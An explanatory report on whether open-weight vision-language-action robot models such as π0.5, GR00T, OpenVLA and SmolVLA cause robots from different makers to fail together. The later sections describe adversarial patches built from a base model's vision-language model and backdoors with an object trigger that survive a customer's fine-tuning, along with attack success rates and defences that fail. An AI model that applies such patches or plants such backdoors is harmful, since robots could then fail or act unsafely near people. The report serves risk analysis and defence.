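# Do open-weight robot foundation models increase or reduce correlated physical risk?

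## What is an open-weight robot model, and when do robots fail together?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot's movements and that engineers can adapt to many machines and tasks, instead of programming each one separately as older methods required. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movement commands. Some of the most widely copied VLAs are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights"), whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. A robot maker can train such a base model further on recordings of its own robot (fine-tuning) and use the resulting model, called a descendant of the base model, in a product.

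Open weights affect physical safety in two opposite ways. A fault in one base model can spread to robots from many makers, which may then fail for the same reason. But each maker can also examine and alter the weights, which customers can't do with a model hosted on its provider's servers. Weighing these effects requires some knowledge of how the models work and what makers do to them before using them in robots.

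### From camera image to movement command

Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the vision-language-action model (VLA) to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google's researchers took a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text, and trained it to output robot actions. In one test, they set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of celebrities and gave the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot moved the can towards the right photograph, using information about Swift that came from the internet, because its robot recordings contained nothing about her.

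*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes modern VLAs as having three parts. A visual encoder turns each patch of a camera image into a numerical vector. A large language model, called the language backbone, combines those vectors with the instruction and, in many systems, the current positions of the robot's joints. An action head then turns the backbone's output into commands, such as a speed for the gripper or a torque for each joint.

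Action heads generate movements in different ways. RT-2 divides each movement quantity into bins and generates the bin numbers one after another, much as a chatbot generates words. This takes longer the more joints the robot has. Others produce all the numbers in a single pass. A newer method, flow matching, starts from random noise and reshapes it in a few steps into a smooth movement. Many models also produce a "chunk" of several future actions from a single observation of the scene. This makes the motion steadier, but the robot acts on an outdated image for part of the time.

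VLAs learn mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task while software records the sensor readings and the operator's actions at each moment. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the sum, over all recorded moments t, of log p(a_t | o_1 … o_t, l). Here a_t is the operator's action, o_1 … o_t are the images and joint readings up to that moment, and l is the instruction. This trains the model to give a high probability to whatever the operator did. The formula has no term for injury or damage, so a model trained this way learns caution around a human hand only if the recordings include examples of it.

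### Four families of open weights

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released the code and weights of its π0 model in the openpi repository on 4 February 2025 (Physical Intelligence, 2025). It added an improved model, π0.5, in September 2025. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, a page from the robotics toolkit of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, lists that model at 4 billion parameters. The repository has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The licence for the weights is less clear. LeRobot states that its converted copy follows openpi's licence, but lists the licence as "gemma", the name of a Google model family with its own terms. The repository includes code for running and fine-tuning the models but not all the training data. It omits the recordings from seven of the company's own robot platforms on which π0 was partly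 trained.

*GR00T.* NVIDIA released the first GR00T N1 in March 2025. NVIDIA (2026) released the 3-billion-parameter version 1.7 in early access on 17 April 2026. It was trained on about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and first-person human video, plus 8,000 hours of simulation. NVIDIA lists its licence as Apache 2.0, but the Hugging Face user hrayo712 pointed out in *License not Apache 2.0* that the model card names the NVIDIA Open Model License. The difference may matter little to a robot maker, since the open-model terms that NVIDIA (2026) published in April also allow commercial use and the distribution of descendants. The fine-tuning scripts are public, and NVIDIA published a subset of the original N1's training data.

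In *Practice Makes Precise*, Docca (2026) introduced a successor, GR00T 2, for NVIDIA on 9 November. It is a "world action model", which predicts a video of the next few seconds together with the movements that would produce them. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that Jim Fan, NVIDIA's robotics director, promised to publish the weights in December. In mid-November, Maldonado (2026) noted in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the weights still had no licence. NVIDIA trained the model on 402,730 hours of head-camera video, among other data, and has published about a quarter of that video (100,000 hours).

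A university-led team released OpenVLA in 2024. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 recorded episodes of robots handling objects (Jayaraj, 2026, *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment*). All of them come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from 21 research institutions that is open to other researchers, so OpenVLA is the family whose training data outsiders can most easily check. π0 was also trained on this collection, so two makers who choose different families may still share some training data.

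Hugging Face published SmolVLA in mid-2025. The weights file in LeRobot's *smolvla_base* repository is 907 megabytes, which at two bytes per parameter implies roughly 450 million parameters, about a ninth as many as π0.5. The repository also includes the training configuration, a fine-tuning notebook and a link to a pick-and-place dataset. Its tags named no licence in late 2025, so a commercial maker would want to clarify the terms before shipping anything.

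Runway, a company known for video generation, announced another open-weight model in September in *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) and promised a public release within months.

### From download to working robot

NVIDIA shows how a developer can adapt a base model to a robot, using the example of a humanoid that picks up an apple and puts it on a plate. The developer downloads the weights and collects demonstrations. An operator in a virtual-reality headset steers a simulated robot while software records every run. NVIDIA gathered 400 runs for this one task over several sessions. The developer then converts the recordings to a standard file format, fine-tunes the model on them, and tests the fine-tuned model in simulation before exporting it to the robot's onboard computer. For a physical version, NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, operators recorded 402 demonstrations on a Unitree G1 humanoid,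 and the company evaluated the result on a real G1.

The amount of data a maker needs varies widely. Physical Intelligence found 1 to 20 hours of recordings enough for a variety of tasks on its own robots, and warned users that π0 "may or may not work for you". By NVIDIA's figures, GR00T 2 needs far less. Across 50 tasks, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations of the task and 95% of the time with five. The five demonstrations took under three minutes of robot data and half an hour of fine-tuning on one desktop graphics card. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, because NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which it had already succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations. Still, if makers need only a few minutes of their own data, more of what their robots do will come straight from the base model.

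Fine-tuning also tends to leave large parts of a model unchanged. Developers usually freeze the visual encoder or train it only lightly, according to Li and colleagues, and in the apple example the language model stays frozen. Training fewer parameters also lowers hardware costs. Jayaraj cites openpi's requirements of 70 gigabytes of graphics memory to retrain the whole model and 22.5 for LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. Two makers who fine-tune the same base model with LoRA will have robots that share most of their parameters exactly.

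The next step is validation on the real machine. Jayaraj, who runs hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, thinks the hard part starts there. After a robot passes its acceptance test, the site changes as cameras shift, grippers soften and dirt builds up over weeks. He calls the resulting mismatch "site drift".

The finished descendant drives the motors only through a conventional controller, software that turns the model's output into motion within the robot's limits on joints, speed and force. A common industrial control loop runs about 1,000 times a second, so it completes about 124 cycles in the 124 milliseconds that GR00T 2 Turbo, the smaller version that runs inside a humanoid, takes to make one prediction. The maker also sets a safety envelope around the controller, which can include a stop that halts the robot regardless of the model's output.

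### What else a maker can use

A robot maker that does not want to run an open model can rent a hosted one. On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and a competitor, Generalist, both opened waiting lists for such services. Under the terms in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a customer uploads recordings, the company fine-tunes its latest model on its own machines, and the robot uses the fine-tuned model through a network gateway. The customer never gets the weights, as Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* explains, and Physical Intelligence can replace the underlying model at any time. The service is still a trial, and 中村 (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, reports that some early uses had connection problems.

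Companies that use a hosted model still share it with others. 中村 names two Physical Intelligence partners that build on its AI: Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry in San Francisco, and Ultra, whose robots pack warehouse orders. Any comparison of open and hosted models therefore compares two ways of depending on a common base.

Some developers license a closed model that runs on the robot itself. Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 to early-access partners this way, and says the model usually adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The robot keeps working without a network, but the partner depends on Google for the model.

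Lastly, a maker can train its own model. Figure, a humanoid company, has developed its own AI systems and has so far talked only of selling them together with its hardware. Such a maker avoids the faults of the public base models, though perhaps not all of them. Many VLAs start from the same few visual encoders and openly available language models, so a robot model trained in-house may still be built on some of the same components as its competitors' models.

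### Failing together

Suppose two makers' robots each fail in 1 trial out of 100. If the failures are independent, both robots fail in the same trial once in 10,000 trials (1/100 × 1/100). If every failure has a cause that affects both robots, they fail together once in 100 trials. Over 10,000 trials, each robot fails about 100 times in either case, but the number of joint failures rises from about 1 to about 100.

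Correlated failure means that robots from different makers fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A shared cause can produce it even if it accounts for only a small share of failures. Suppose two robots each fail in 1 trial in 100, and one in ten of those failures comes from a cause common to both, while the rest are independent. The two then fail together in about 1 trial in 925, nearly eleven times the rate if all their failures were independent.

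The effect grows with the number of robots. If 1,000 such robots fail independently, about ten fail in each round of trials and rarely more than twenty, which repair crews and insurers can plan for. If the cause is always common, all 1,000 fail in one round out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. Real robots do not work in matched rounds, so for them "together" is best read as "before anyone has noticed the first failures and corrected the other machines".

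Four kinds of shared cause can bring this about, and they differ in who sets them off and when.

An ordinary scene can make the model fail without anyone intending it. For example, a visual encoder that a dozen makers have all left frozen might register a glass jug against a bright window as empty space. Such failures would occur at different times, as each robot encountered a scene like this. Many everyday faults may not be shared across robots at all. Jayaraj writes that a fault on one production line often does not carry over to the next, because site drift differs from customer to customer. He bases this on experience and gives no counts, but if he is right, a good share of ordinary failures would stay independent however many makers used the same base model.

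In a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses the timing. The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern designed to make a vision model err, but attackers can also manipulate the wording of instructions. Anyone can download an open base model and test attacks on it privately, and a pattern that works on several models derived from it could appear in many places on the same day.

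A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be an object in view or a particular position of the robot's joints. The robot performs normally until the trigger appears, so it can pass a maker's acceptance tests. Li and colleagues regard the supply of demonstrations as a weak point because VLAs often learn from recordings from varied and possibly unvetted sources.

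A software defect is in the code around the model, so replacing the weights would not fix it. The LeRobot toolkit includes SmolVLA and versions of π0 and π0.5, and NVIDIA and Hugging Face have added GR00T 1.7. A bug in LeRobot, such as an error in the order of the joints, could therefore affect makers that chose different base models.

### When a failed task becomes an injury

Physical risk is the chance that a robot's movements injure someone or damage property, weighted by how bad the harm would be. Task failure is a much broader category that includes harmless failures, such as a humanoid dropping an apple.

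The controller, safety envelope and safety stop stand between the model's error and a person. They can cut short a swing that is too fast or too strong, whatever caused it. Where they work, a fault shared by a thousand robots may halt them all instead of making them hit people, though a mass halt is costly and in some settings dangerous in itself. These layers can't catch every error. A robot that pours bleach into a drinking glass at a permitted speed breaks no rule that a controller can check. Jayaraj adds that even cautious filtering of a model's commands can shift the moment of contact and so create a new failure.

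Robots from different developers may also share protective layers. The apple demonstration relies on a ready-made, learned controller for the robot's whole body, and any developer who follows NVIDIA's guide will use the same one. Google has moved some of this protection into its hosted reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can detect people nearby and trigger a safe stop if they come too close. A stop that relies on a learned model to perceive the room may fail when the model makes an error, whereas a pressure-sensitive floor mat is not affected by such errors.

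Most experiments on VLAs measure the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. A dropped apple and a crushed finger each count as one failure, and a trial in which the robot knocks over a bystander but still delivers the apple counts as a success.

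## How many robots descend from the same few open models?

Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, lists a little over 1,000 descendants of π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7 combined. This count doesn't measure how many robots use them, since some may never have controlled a real robot arm, and a company could run a single unlisted descendant on thousands of machines.

The lists depend on uploaders, who can name a descendant's base model in a short header above its description. For example, the header of NVIDIA's *GR00T H N1.7*, from the company's medical-technology group, names GR00T N1.7. Hugging Face adds up these declarations for each base model.

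| Base model | Listed fine-tuned descendants | Downloads | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (LeRobot's conversion) | 328 | 21,342 in a month | August 2026 |
| SmolVLA | 631 | 25,344 in a month | September 2025 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 78 | – | July 2026 |
| OpenVLA | – | 318,000 (period not stated) | June 2025 |

The descendant counts were taken too far apart in time to rank the model families. Hugging Face's *SmolVLA* reached 631 descendants within a few months of its release, and the total has probably grown since. Such counts can grow quickly. In a January 2026 copy of its page, LeRobot's version of π0.5 had one fine-tuned descendant and 1,725 downloads in the previous month. By 22 August, it had 328 descendants and 21,342 monthly downloads. These figures exclude people who took the weights directly from Physical Intelligence.

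GR00T N1.7, released in April, gained descendants at a similar pace. Each descendant's page shows the running total for its base model. That total was 18 at the end of May (m3, *GR00T N1.7*), 61 at the end of June (pravsels, *groot1.7_block_stack_20k*) and 78 on 19 July (allros, *GR00T N1.7*). Both GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 were therefore gaining between one and two listed descendants a day.

OpenVLA's 318,000 downloads are about twelve times SmolVLA's, but they probably reflect research more than products. Besides the main model, the OpenVLA team's page listed four versions fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that researchers use to compare models. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users. LeRobot's sample code loads the model by name, so every new cloud machine that runs it may download the whole file again. Only 125 Hugging Face users had "liked" OpenVLA's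 main model when its page showed 318,000 downloads.

### Test runs, duplicates and private models

Many of the listed descendants are practice runs. The user m3 trained one on five recorded episodes for 100 steps, labelled it "Smoke-test only", and warned that it would not work outside its training data. The user pravsels uploaded a GR00T descendant for stacking blocks and linked to an earlier upload for the same task. LucaFrat trained *GR00T fine-tune* for 3,000 steps, then published a second model trained on the same dataset for 15,000 steps. *pi05-robot-finetuned*, a π0.5 descendant by execbat, has a blank description.

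Others come from contests and research projects. *SmolVLA HSR V1*, by ashley77, adapts SmolVLA for a mobile-robot challenge at ICRA 2026, a robotics conference. openEuler, an open-source operating-system project, published a π0.5 descendant in LeRobot format that picks up bananas with a small hobbyist arm. *smolvla_busybox_buttons_25k*, by pravsels, is a SmolVLA descendant trained to press buttons.

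Few people seem to use these descendants. Eight of those made by the users named here had between 1 and 62 downloads in the previous month, and five of the eight had three or fewer. They are not a random sample, but each had far fewer downloads than the π0.5 base model, which has 21,342 a month. Developers mostly download the base model and make their own descendant from it.

The models developers fine-tune themselves usually don't appear on the list. In *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor*, hardware maker Seeed Studio's guide for its own robot arm, the fine-tuning command saves the model to a folder on the developer's computer, and the developer then copies it to the robot. Publishing it would take an extra step, and a company has little reason to give competitors a model trained on its own recordings.

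Duplicate uploads can also cause a model's descendants to be undercounted. Other accounts have re-uploaded GR00T N1.7 with NVIDIA's description attached, and OpenVLA has at least one such duplicate too. If a developer starts from a duplicate and names it as the base model, the original's total doesn't include the new descendant. Some copies also differ from the original. Tensor Auto's *pi05_base* is a copy of another user's π0.5 weights "with the missing language embeddings fixed". (Embeddings are the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model.) The note implies that an earlier conversion lacked them, so developers who both say they use π0.5 may have started from different files.

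A third gap is in later generations of descendants. LeRobot intends its *pi052 base*, a descendant of π0.5, as a starting point for further fine-tuning. Developers who use it will name it, rather than π0.5, as their base model.

Removing every practice run from the lists would hardly change the estimate of how many robots share a fault, because almost nobody uses those models. Adding the missing commercial descendants could change it a great deal. The lists are therefore better evidence of how many people experiment with a model family than of how many robots depend on it.

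### Which companies use the models themselves?

NVIDIA has named several companies that work with GR00T models. In May 2025 The Decoder's *Captive to industry, robots now dream of work* listed AeiRobot, Foxlink, Lightwheel and NEURA Robotics as early adopters of GR00T N1.5. AeiRobot used the model to direct industrial pick-and-place work in ordinary language. Foxlink hoped to make its industrial robots more flexible, and Lightwheel was checking synthetic training data.

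The licence probably kept such work at the pilot stage. NVIDIA released N1, N1.5 and N1.6 under a non-commercial licence, according to *rskill gr00t n17 libero* from OpenRAL, a third-party robotics software project. A company could still have signed a separate agreement with NVIDIA. When version 1.7 came out in April 2026, NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* announcement said the new licence removed the barrier to moving from prototypes to deployment. Any large fleet running GR00T under its public licence would therefore be less than a year old.

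The list for GR00T 2 is more specific. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying it to factory automation for building servers, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. MicroAGI has used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, to train it further to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm. Only Foxconn's project sounds close to regular production, and none of these descriptions includes the number of robots.

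There is much less public evidence of companies using openpi. The clearest link to a commercial robot is a contest entry, *Pi05 LoRA Adapters (Kuavo-5, Leju Challenge)*, which adapts π0.5 to a humanoid made by the Chinese company Leju Robotics. Weave Robotics and Ultra build on Physical Intelligence's AI, as the previous section described, but their robots may not run the public weights. Companies may be using openpi without announcing it, since the Apache licence on the code does not require them to.

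Many announcements that seem to show wide adoption of GR00T concern other NVIDIA products. NVIDIA (2025) named Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Figure AI, Franka Robotics, Skild AI and others as adopters of its "Isaac and Omniverse technologies", which include simulators and development tools as well as models. Figure develops its own AI systems, so its inclusion is not evidence that its robots run GR00T. In January NVIDIA (2026) described new machines from Caterpillar, LG Electronics and others as "built on NVIDIA technologies", which could mean only that they contain an NVIDIA chip.

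The name GR00T adds to the confusion because NVIDIA also uses it for a development platform and for tools that generate training data. NVIDIA names twelve humanoid makers and AI providers, including 1X, Agility, NEURA and Skild AI, that are adding parts of the GR00T platform to their development work. Its examples are Isaac Teleop (for steering robots remotely), Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab (for simulation) and Isaac ROS (for running software on the robot). They do not include the GR00T model. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) likewise lists partners "using these technologies" but does not specify whether each one uses the new model, the new simulator or both.

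Two makers who train their own models in the same simulator may both end up with robots that misjudge friction if the simulator gets friction wrong. But their models don't share weights, so there is no particular reason to expect an adversarial patch developed against GR00T to work on their robots. Counting every NVIDIA customer as a GR00T user would greatly exaggerate how many robots share a base model.

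### The models behind the base models

Each of the four families began as a VLM, and each began from a different one.

OpenVLA comes from Prismatic, a VLM from academic researchers. The name survives in OpenVLA's files, where the main code file is called "modeling_prismatic.py".

Physical Intelligence made π0.5 from Google's PaliGemma, which is why LeRobot distributes it under Google's Gemma licence. PaliGemma has about 3 billion parameters and π0.5 about 4 billion, so most of π0.5's parameters started out as Google's. The contest entry for the Leju humanoid depends on both companies. It contains only the small set of parameters added by LoRA, so anyone who wants to run it must separately obtain the 14.4-gigabyte π0.5 base model and PaliGemma's tokenizer, which splits text into units.

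Hugging Face built SmolVLA on the 500-million-parameter version of its own vision-language model, SmolVLM2. LeRobot's tags for SmolVLA list that model and an Apache 2.0 licence, though the licence was missing from the tags in late 2025. Developers can also skip SmolVLA and use Hugging Face's command for training a new action head from scratch on the pretrained vision-language model. The command runs for 200,000 steps, compared with 20,000 in Hugging Face's fine-tuning example. The resulting model shares SmolVLA's vision and language components but does not descend from it.

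The VLM behind GR00T has changed between versions. NVIDIA built N1.7 on Cosmos-Reason2-2B. According to that VLM's model card, NVIDIA made it by further training Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GR00T N1.7 may therefore have faults that Qwen3-VL learned from its own training data. NVIDIA has given two accounts of the VLM behind N1.6. *GR00T N1.6* (2025) describes an internal variant of Cosmos with 2 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's later developer guide says that N1.7's VLM replaced one called Eagle. On either account, a weakness in N1.6's VLM may be absent from N1.7, and a robot maker that upgrades may lose some faults and gain others.

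A fault specific to one VLM should therefore stay mostly within one family. The separation is only partial because the families also share training data and visual components (see the previous section). The next section examines whether such a fault survives fine-tuning.

### GR00T 2 and the purchase of Hugging Face

GR00T 2 could bring more robots under one base model. NVIDIA built it on Cosmos, its family of models that predict how scenes will develop. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) gives December as the release date for GR00T 2's code and weights. NVIDIA included the model in an announcement of new open models on 1 December, but the announcement alone doesn't show that anyone can download the weights. Until NVIDIA publishes the weights and a licence, the companies trying GR00T 2 are partners NVIDIA has chosen.

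A feature called X-Adapt may make GR00T 2's descendants more alike than those of earlier models. It lets a robot learn a task from demonstrations by people or by other robots. In one test that 易 describes, a robot learned from human demonstrations alone to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and succeeded 65% of the time. In another, a robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after people demonstrated the task with a hand-held gripper. The robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements. But several makers could now start from the same weights and train on the same demonstrations, and their robots would then share any bad habits in those demonstrations.

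Every maker that adopts GR00T 2 would also start with its known weaknesses. Infobae reports that the model does not yet process touch data directly and sometimes overlooks subtle errors, such as a screw left half turned. A humanoid trying to wipe up a liquid with a towel under its foot succeeded in fewer than half its attempts.

Competition could spread robots across more model families. Runway's Praxis-1 would add another open family if the company releases it as promised. Runway may not be fully independent of NVIDIA, though. In June, Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) named it among the first members of a coalition supporting Cosmos, but membership does not show that Praxis-1 contains any NVIDIA weights.

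General-purpose hosted models are another competitor. According to 易, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the two-armed tasks of a robotics benchmark called RoboDojo, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another, RoboLab-120. Astra took 18.56 seconds to produce an output, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo needs for a prediction, so it is too slow for any job that requires quick reactions. It could still plan a task while a faster model moves the arm. If makers combine the two, their robots will share a hosted model as well as an open one.

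The largest change in who controls these models came in September 2026, when NVIDIA confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. The Next Web put the price at $12.93 billion and reported that NVIDIA had promised to keep the download site open. Hugging Face also makes SmolVLA, the VLM behind it, and the LeRobot toolkit, so NVIDIA will own two of the four model families and the software many developers use to work with a third, π0.5.

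NVIDIA and Hugging Face had already brought GR00T 1.7 into LeRobot, and NVIDIA planned to add Cosmos 3. In Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*, NVIDIA vice president Kari Briski says the company contributes more AI models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else.

Common ownership does not make the weights of SmolVLA and GR00T any more alike, so it creates no new shared weakness in the models themselves. But one company's decisions and security now affect most of this supply, and hackers have already broken into Hugging Face once, in July 2026. NVIDIA's policy on open models also matters more now. Mint reports that when Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive for 11 days in November, some supporters of open models wondered whether the company would stay as committed to them without him. Briski called open models "a long-term commitment for Nvidia".

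## Do retrained descendants keep the weaknesses of their base model?

In most experiments published since 2025, descendants kept much of their base model's weakness. Researchers either make adversarial patches, which exploit errors a public model already makes, or plant a backdoor in the model before its release, then test versions that have been trained further. Neither method covers the everyday mistakes that robots make without an attacker, which may not carry over in the same way.

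Most of the tests use LIBERO's Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites, each with ten simulated tasks. The results are task success rates, so they do not measure injuries.

### Patches made from the VLM alone

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked how much harm an attacker could do without access to any VLA. They made adversarial patches using only Prismatic, the public VLM behind OpenVLA, then tested them on OpenVLA and on UniVLA, which a different team built from Prismatic.

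They reasoned that a VLA inherits its VLM's ability to describe what is in an image and its ability to link the words of an instruction to the right object. Robot recordings are far fewer and less varied than a VLM's training data, so fine-tuning should leave both abilities and their flaws largely in place. The versions of OpenVLA and UniVLA in the test had gone through two more rounds of training since Prismatic, one to become a VLA and one on LIBERO.

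Each patch covered 5% of the camera image at a random position. A patch that size can hide an object the robot needs, so the researchers also tested random-noise and plain grey patches. They ran 500 trials per suite and averaged the results over five patches. The table gives the average task success rate across the four suites.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
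| Plain grey | 48.2% | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% | 94.6% |
| Made on the model's own VLM | 33.2% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

More than half of the performance loss in OpenVLA and UniVLA came from having any patch in view. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by about 20 percentage points and UniVLA's by about 26. Patches made on Prismatic lowered performance by a further 16 and 22 points, and only this extra loss is evidence that the models inherited a weakness from Prismatic.

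Even so, a shared patch can make two makers' robots fail together much more often. Without a patch, OpenVLA failed in 31% of trials and UniVLA in 7%. If the two models' failures were independent in each condition, both would fail about 2% of the time without a patch, about 17% with random noise in view, and about 36% with a Prismatic patch.

The attacker also did not need to know where the robot worked. Pang and colleagues made a second set of patches from BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots, and tested them on the same simulated tasks. With these patches, OpenVLA succeeded in 32.9% of trials and UniVLA in 46.85%, almost the same rates as with patches made from LIBERO images.

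Inherited weakness mattered most when the robot had to pick out an object by its position. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded 66% of the time with random noise in view and 39% with a Prismatic patch. On the Long suite, the figures were 21.5% and 13.2%. The researchers say this gap is smaller because long tasks fail for many reasons besides poor perception.

To check that descent from Prismatic was responsible, they also made patches on two other VLMs and tried them on OpenVLA. LLaVA-1.5 has the same language backbone as Prismatic but a different visual encoder. Its patches reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 43.8%, about five points below the result for random noise. PaliGemma has a different language backbone and lacks one of Prismatic's two visual encoders, and its patches (48.7%) did no more harm than noise. A shared language backbone therefore accounts for only a small part of the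 effect, and a patch has to be made on a VLM close to the one OpenVLA was built from.

### Why π0.5 resisted

Pang and colleagues made new patches for π0.5 on its own VLM, PaliGemma, one for each of the two camera views π0.5 uses. π0.5's success rate fell from 96.6% to 93.6%, only a percentage point lower than with random noise.

They offer two explanations. Physical Intelligence changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters while training π0.5, so a flaw in the original VLM may no longer exist in the same form. Also, π0.5's action head uses flow matching, whose repeated steps may smooth out a disturbance before it reaches the motors. Both are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them, because π0.5 differs from OpenVLA in both respects. Obstruction in general also affects π0.5 less. Random noise lowered its performance by 2 points and OpenVLA's by 20, so part of the difference may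 be unrelated to inheritance.

Descent alone also doesn't explain why the patches that harmed π0.5 most came from OpenVLA, a model outside its family. They cut its success rate to 87.7% when made from LIBERO images and to 82.9% when made from BridgeData V2. The experiments below on patches that transfer between VLAs suggest a reason.

Pang and colleagues ran these trials in simulation and on still photographs, not on a physical robot, and added the patches to the images digitally. A printed patch has to work despite glare, shadows and a moving camera, and their results can't show how much of the effect would remain.

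### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

An attacker who can tamper with a base model before its release has more control over what a descendant inherits. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a method called INFUSE to test whether a backdoor planted at that stage would survive fine-tuning by an honest customer. The imagined attacker controls the base model but never sees the customer's recordings and has no part in the fine-tuning. Such an attacker could be a dishonest developer, someone who breaks into a download site, or the uploader of a duplicate like those of GR00T and OpenVLA on Hugging Face.

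The researchers planted backdoors in OpenVLA, π0.5 and SpatialVLA, another open VLA, using an ordinary object such as a blue mug as the trigger. They then fine-tuned each model on clean recordings, as a customer would, and compared its performance with and without the trigger object in the scene.

They scored the result with a formula that combines damage and concealment:

attack success = (1 − b₁/c₁) × (b₀/c₀), up to a maximum of 100%

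Here b₁ and b₀ are the backdoored model's task success rates with and without the trigger in view, and c₁ and c₀ are the same rates for a model without a backdoor. The first factor is high if the trigger ruins the robot's performance. The second is high if the robot otherwise works normally, so that a maker's tests would not reveal anything wrong.

On the Spatial suite, for example, the backdoored OpenVLA succeeded in 95.6% of trials without the trigger and 2.0% with it. The clean model succeeded in 96.9% and 96.2%, respectively. The score is (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%.

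The name "attack success" is a little misleading, because the formula measures whether the robot failed at its own task when the mug appeared, not whether it made the movement the attacker intended. A high score therefore shows that an outsider can make the robot fail by showing it the mug, but not that they can steer it towards a person.

After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor attack's success rate averaged 95.3% on OpenVLA and 85.9% on π0.5, compared with 31.7% and 45.2% for BadVLA, an earlier backdoor method. On SpatialVLA, tested on a different simulated benchmark, the rate was 91.7%, compared with 39.4% for BadVLA. On a real Franka arm running a fine-tuned OpenVLA, it was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA.

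### Why the backdoor stayed in place

Zhou and colleagues compared OpenVLA's parameters before and after fine-tuning on several sets of clean recordings from simulation and a real robot. The visual encoder, the language backbone and the layer that connects them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that processes joint positions. INFUSE places the backdoor in the parts that barely change, so the customer's fine-tuning hardly changes it.

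A comparison of two backdoor placements supports this explanation. Clean fine-tuning cut attack success to 10.8% when the researchers put the backdoor in the parts that change most, but left it at 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model. These results also fit Li and colleagues' description of developers freezing the visual encoder or training it only lightly. Fine-tuning is good at removing faults from the parts it rewrites, but those mostly turn a model's understanding of the scene into movements for a particular robot.

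*BadVLA* (2025) reported average attack success between 96% and 98% on OpenVLA, depending on the trigger, calculated with the same formula. It also reported that the backdoor withstood fine-tuning, but in its procedure the attacker carries out the last stage of training and keeps the visual part frozen throughout. When Zhou and colleagues let an ordinary customer do the fine-tuning, about two-thirds of the effect disappeared.

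BadVLA also plants its response to the trigger in the visual part of the model, which should be one of the places where it is most likely to survive retraining. Location alone therefore can't explain why one backdoor survived so much better than the other. Small changes in the stable parts, or larger ones elsewhere, were apparently enough to disrupt the older method.

### Attempts to remove it

Zhou and colleagues tested three defences on the fine-tuned OpenVLA. They first degraded the camera images to try to stop the model recognising the trigger. Heavy JPEG compression lowered attack success from 95.3% to 87.5%, and strong random noise lowered it to 91.5%. Neither helped much, probably because a trigger such as a mug is still recognisable in a poor image.

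The third defence reset a selected share of the model's modules (the blocks that make up the network) to try to remove suspicious behaviour. Attack success was still 94.6% after resetting 5% of them and 90.4% after resetting 20%. Performance without the trigger fell only slightly, from 95.0% to 93.2%.

This result gives little support to the idea that a maker with access to the weights can clean a model, though it covers only one simple repair. A reset can work only if it replaces the parts that hold the backdoor with values the maker can trust, and someone who downloaded a tampered base model may have no clean copy to restore from. The result doesn't show whether better inspection methods could locate the fault first.

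### How far the backdoor results reach

The test conditions in the simulations of OpenVLA and π0.5 favoured the attacker. The researchers planted the backdoor while training on one part of the LIBERO benchmark, then fine-tuned and tested the models on other parts of it. A real customer would probably have a different robot, room and set of objects.

The SpatialVLA test involved a bigger change, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on real recordings from the Bridge dataset and tested it on SimplerEnv, a separate simulated benchmark. Attack success was still 91.7%, but the clean model succeeded only 17% to 29% of the time on three of the four tasks. A trigger can't do much more harm to a robot that usually fails anyway, and the attack score on these tasks depends on a small number of successes.

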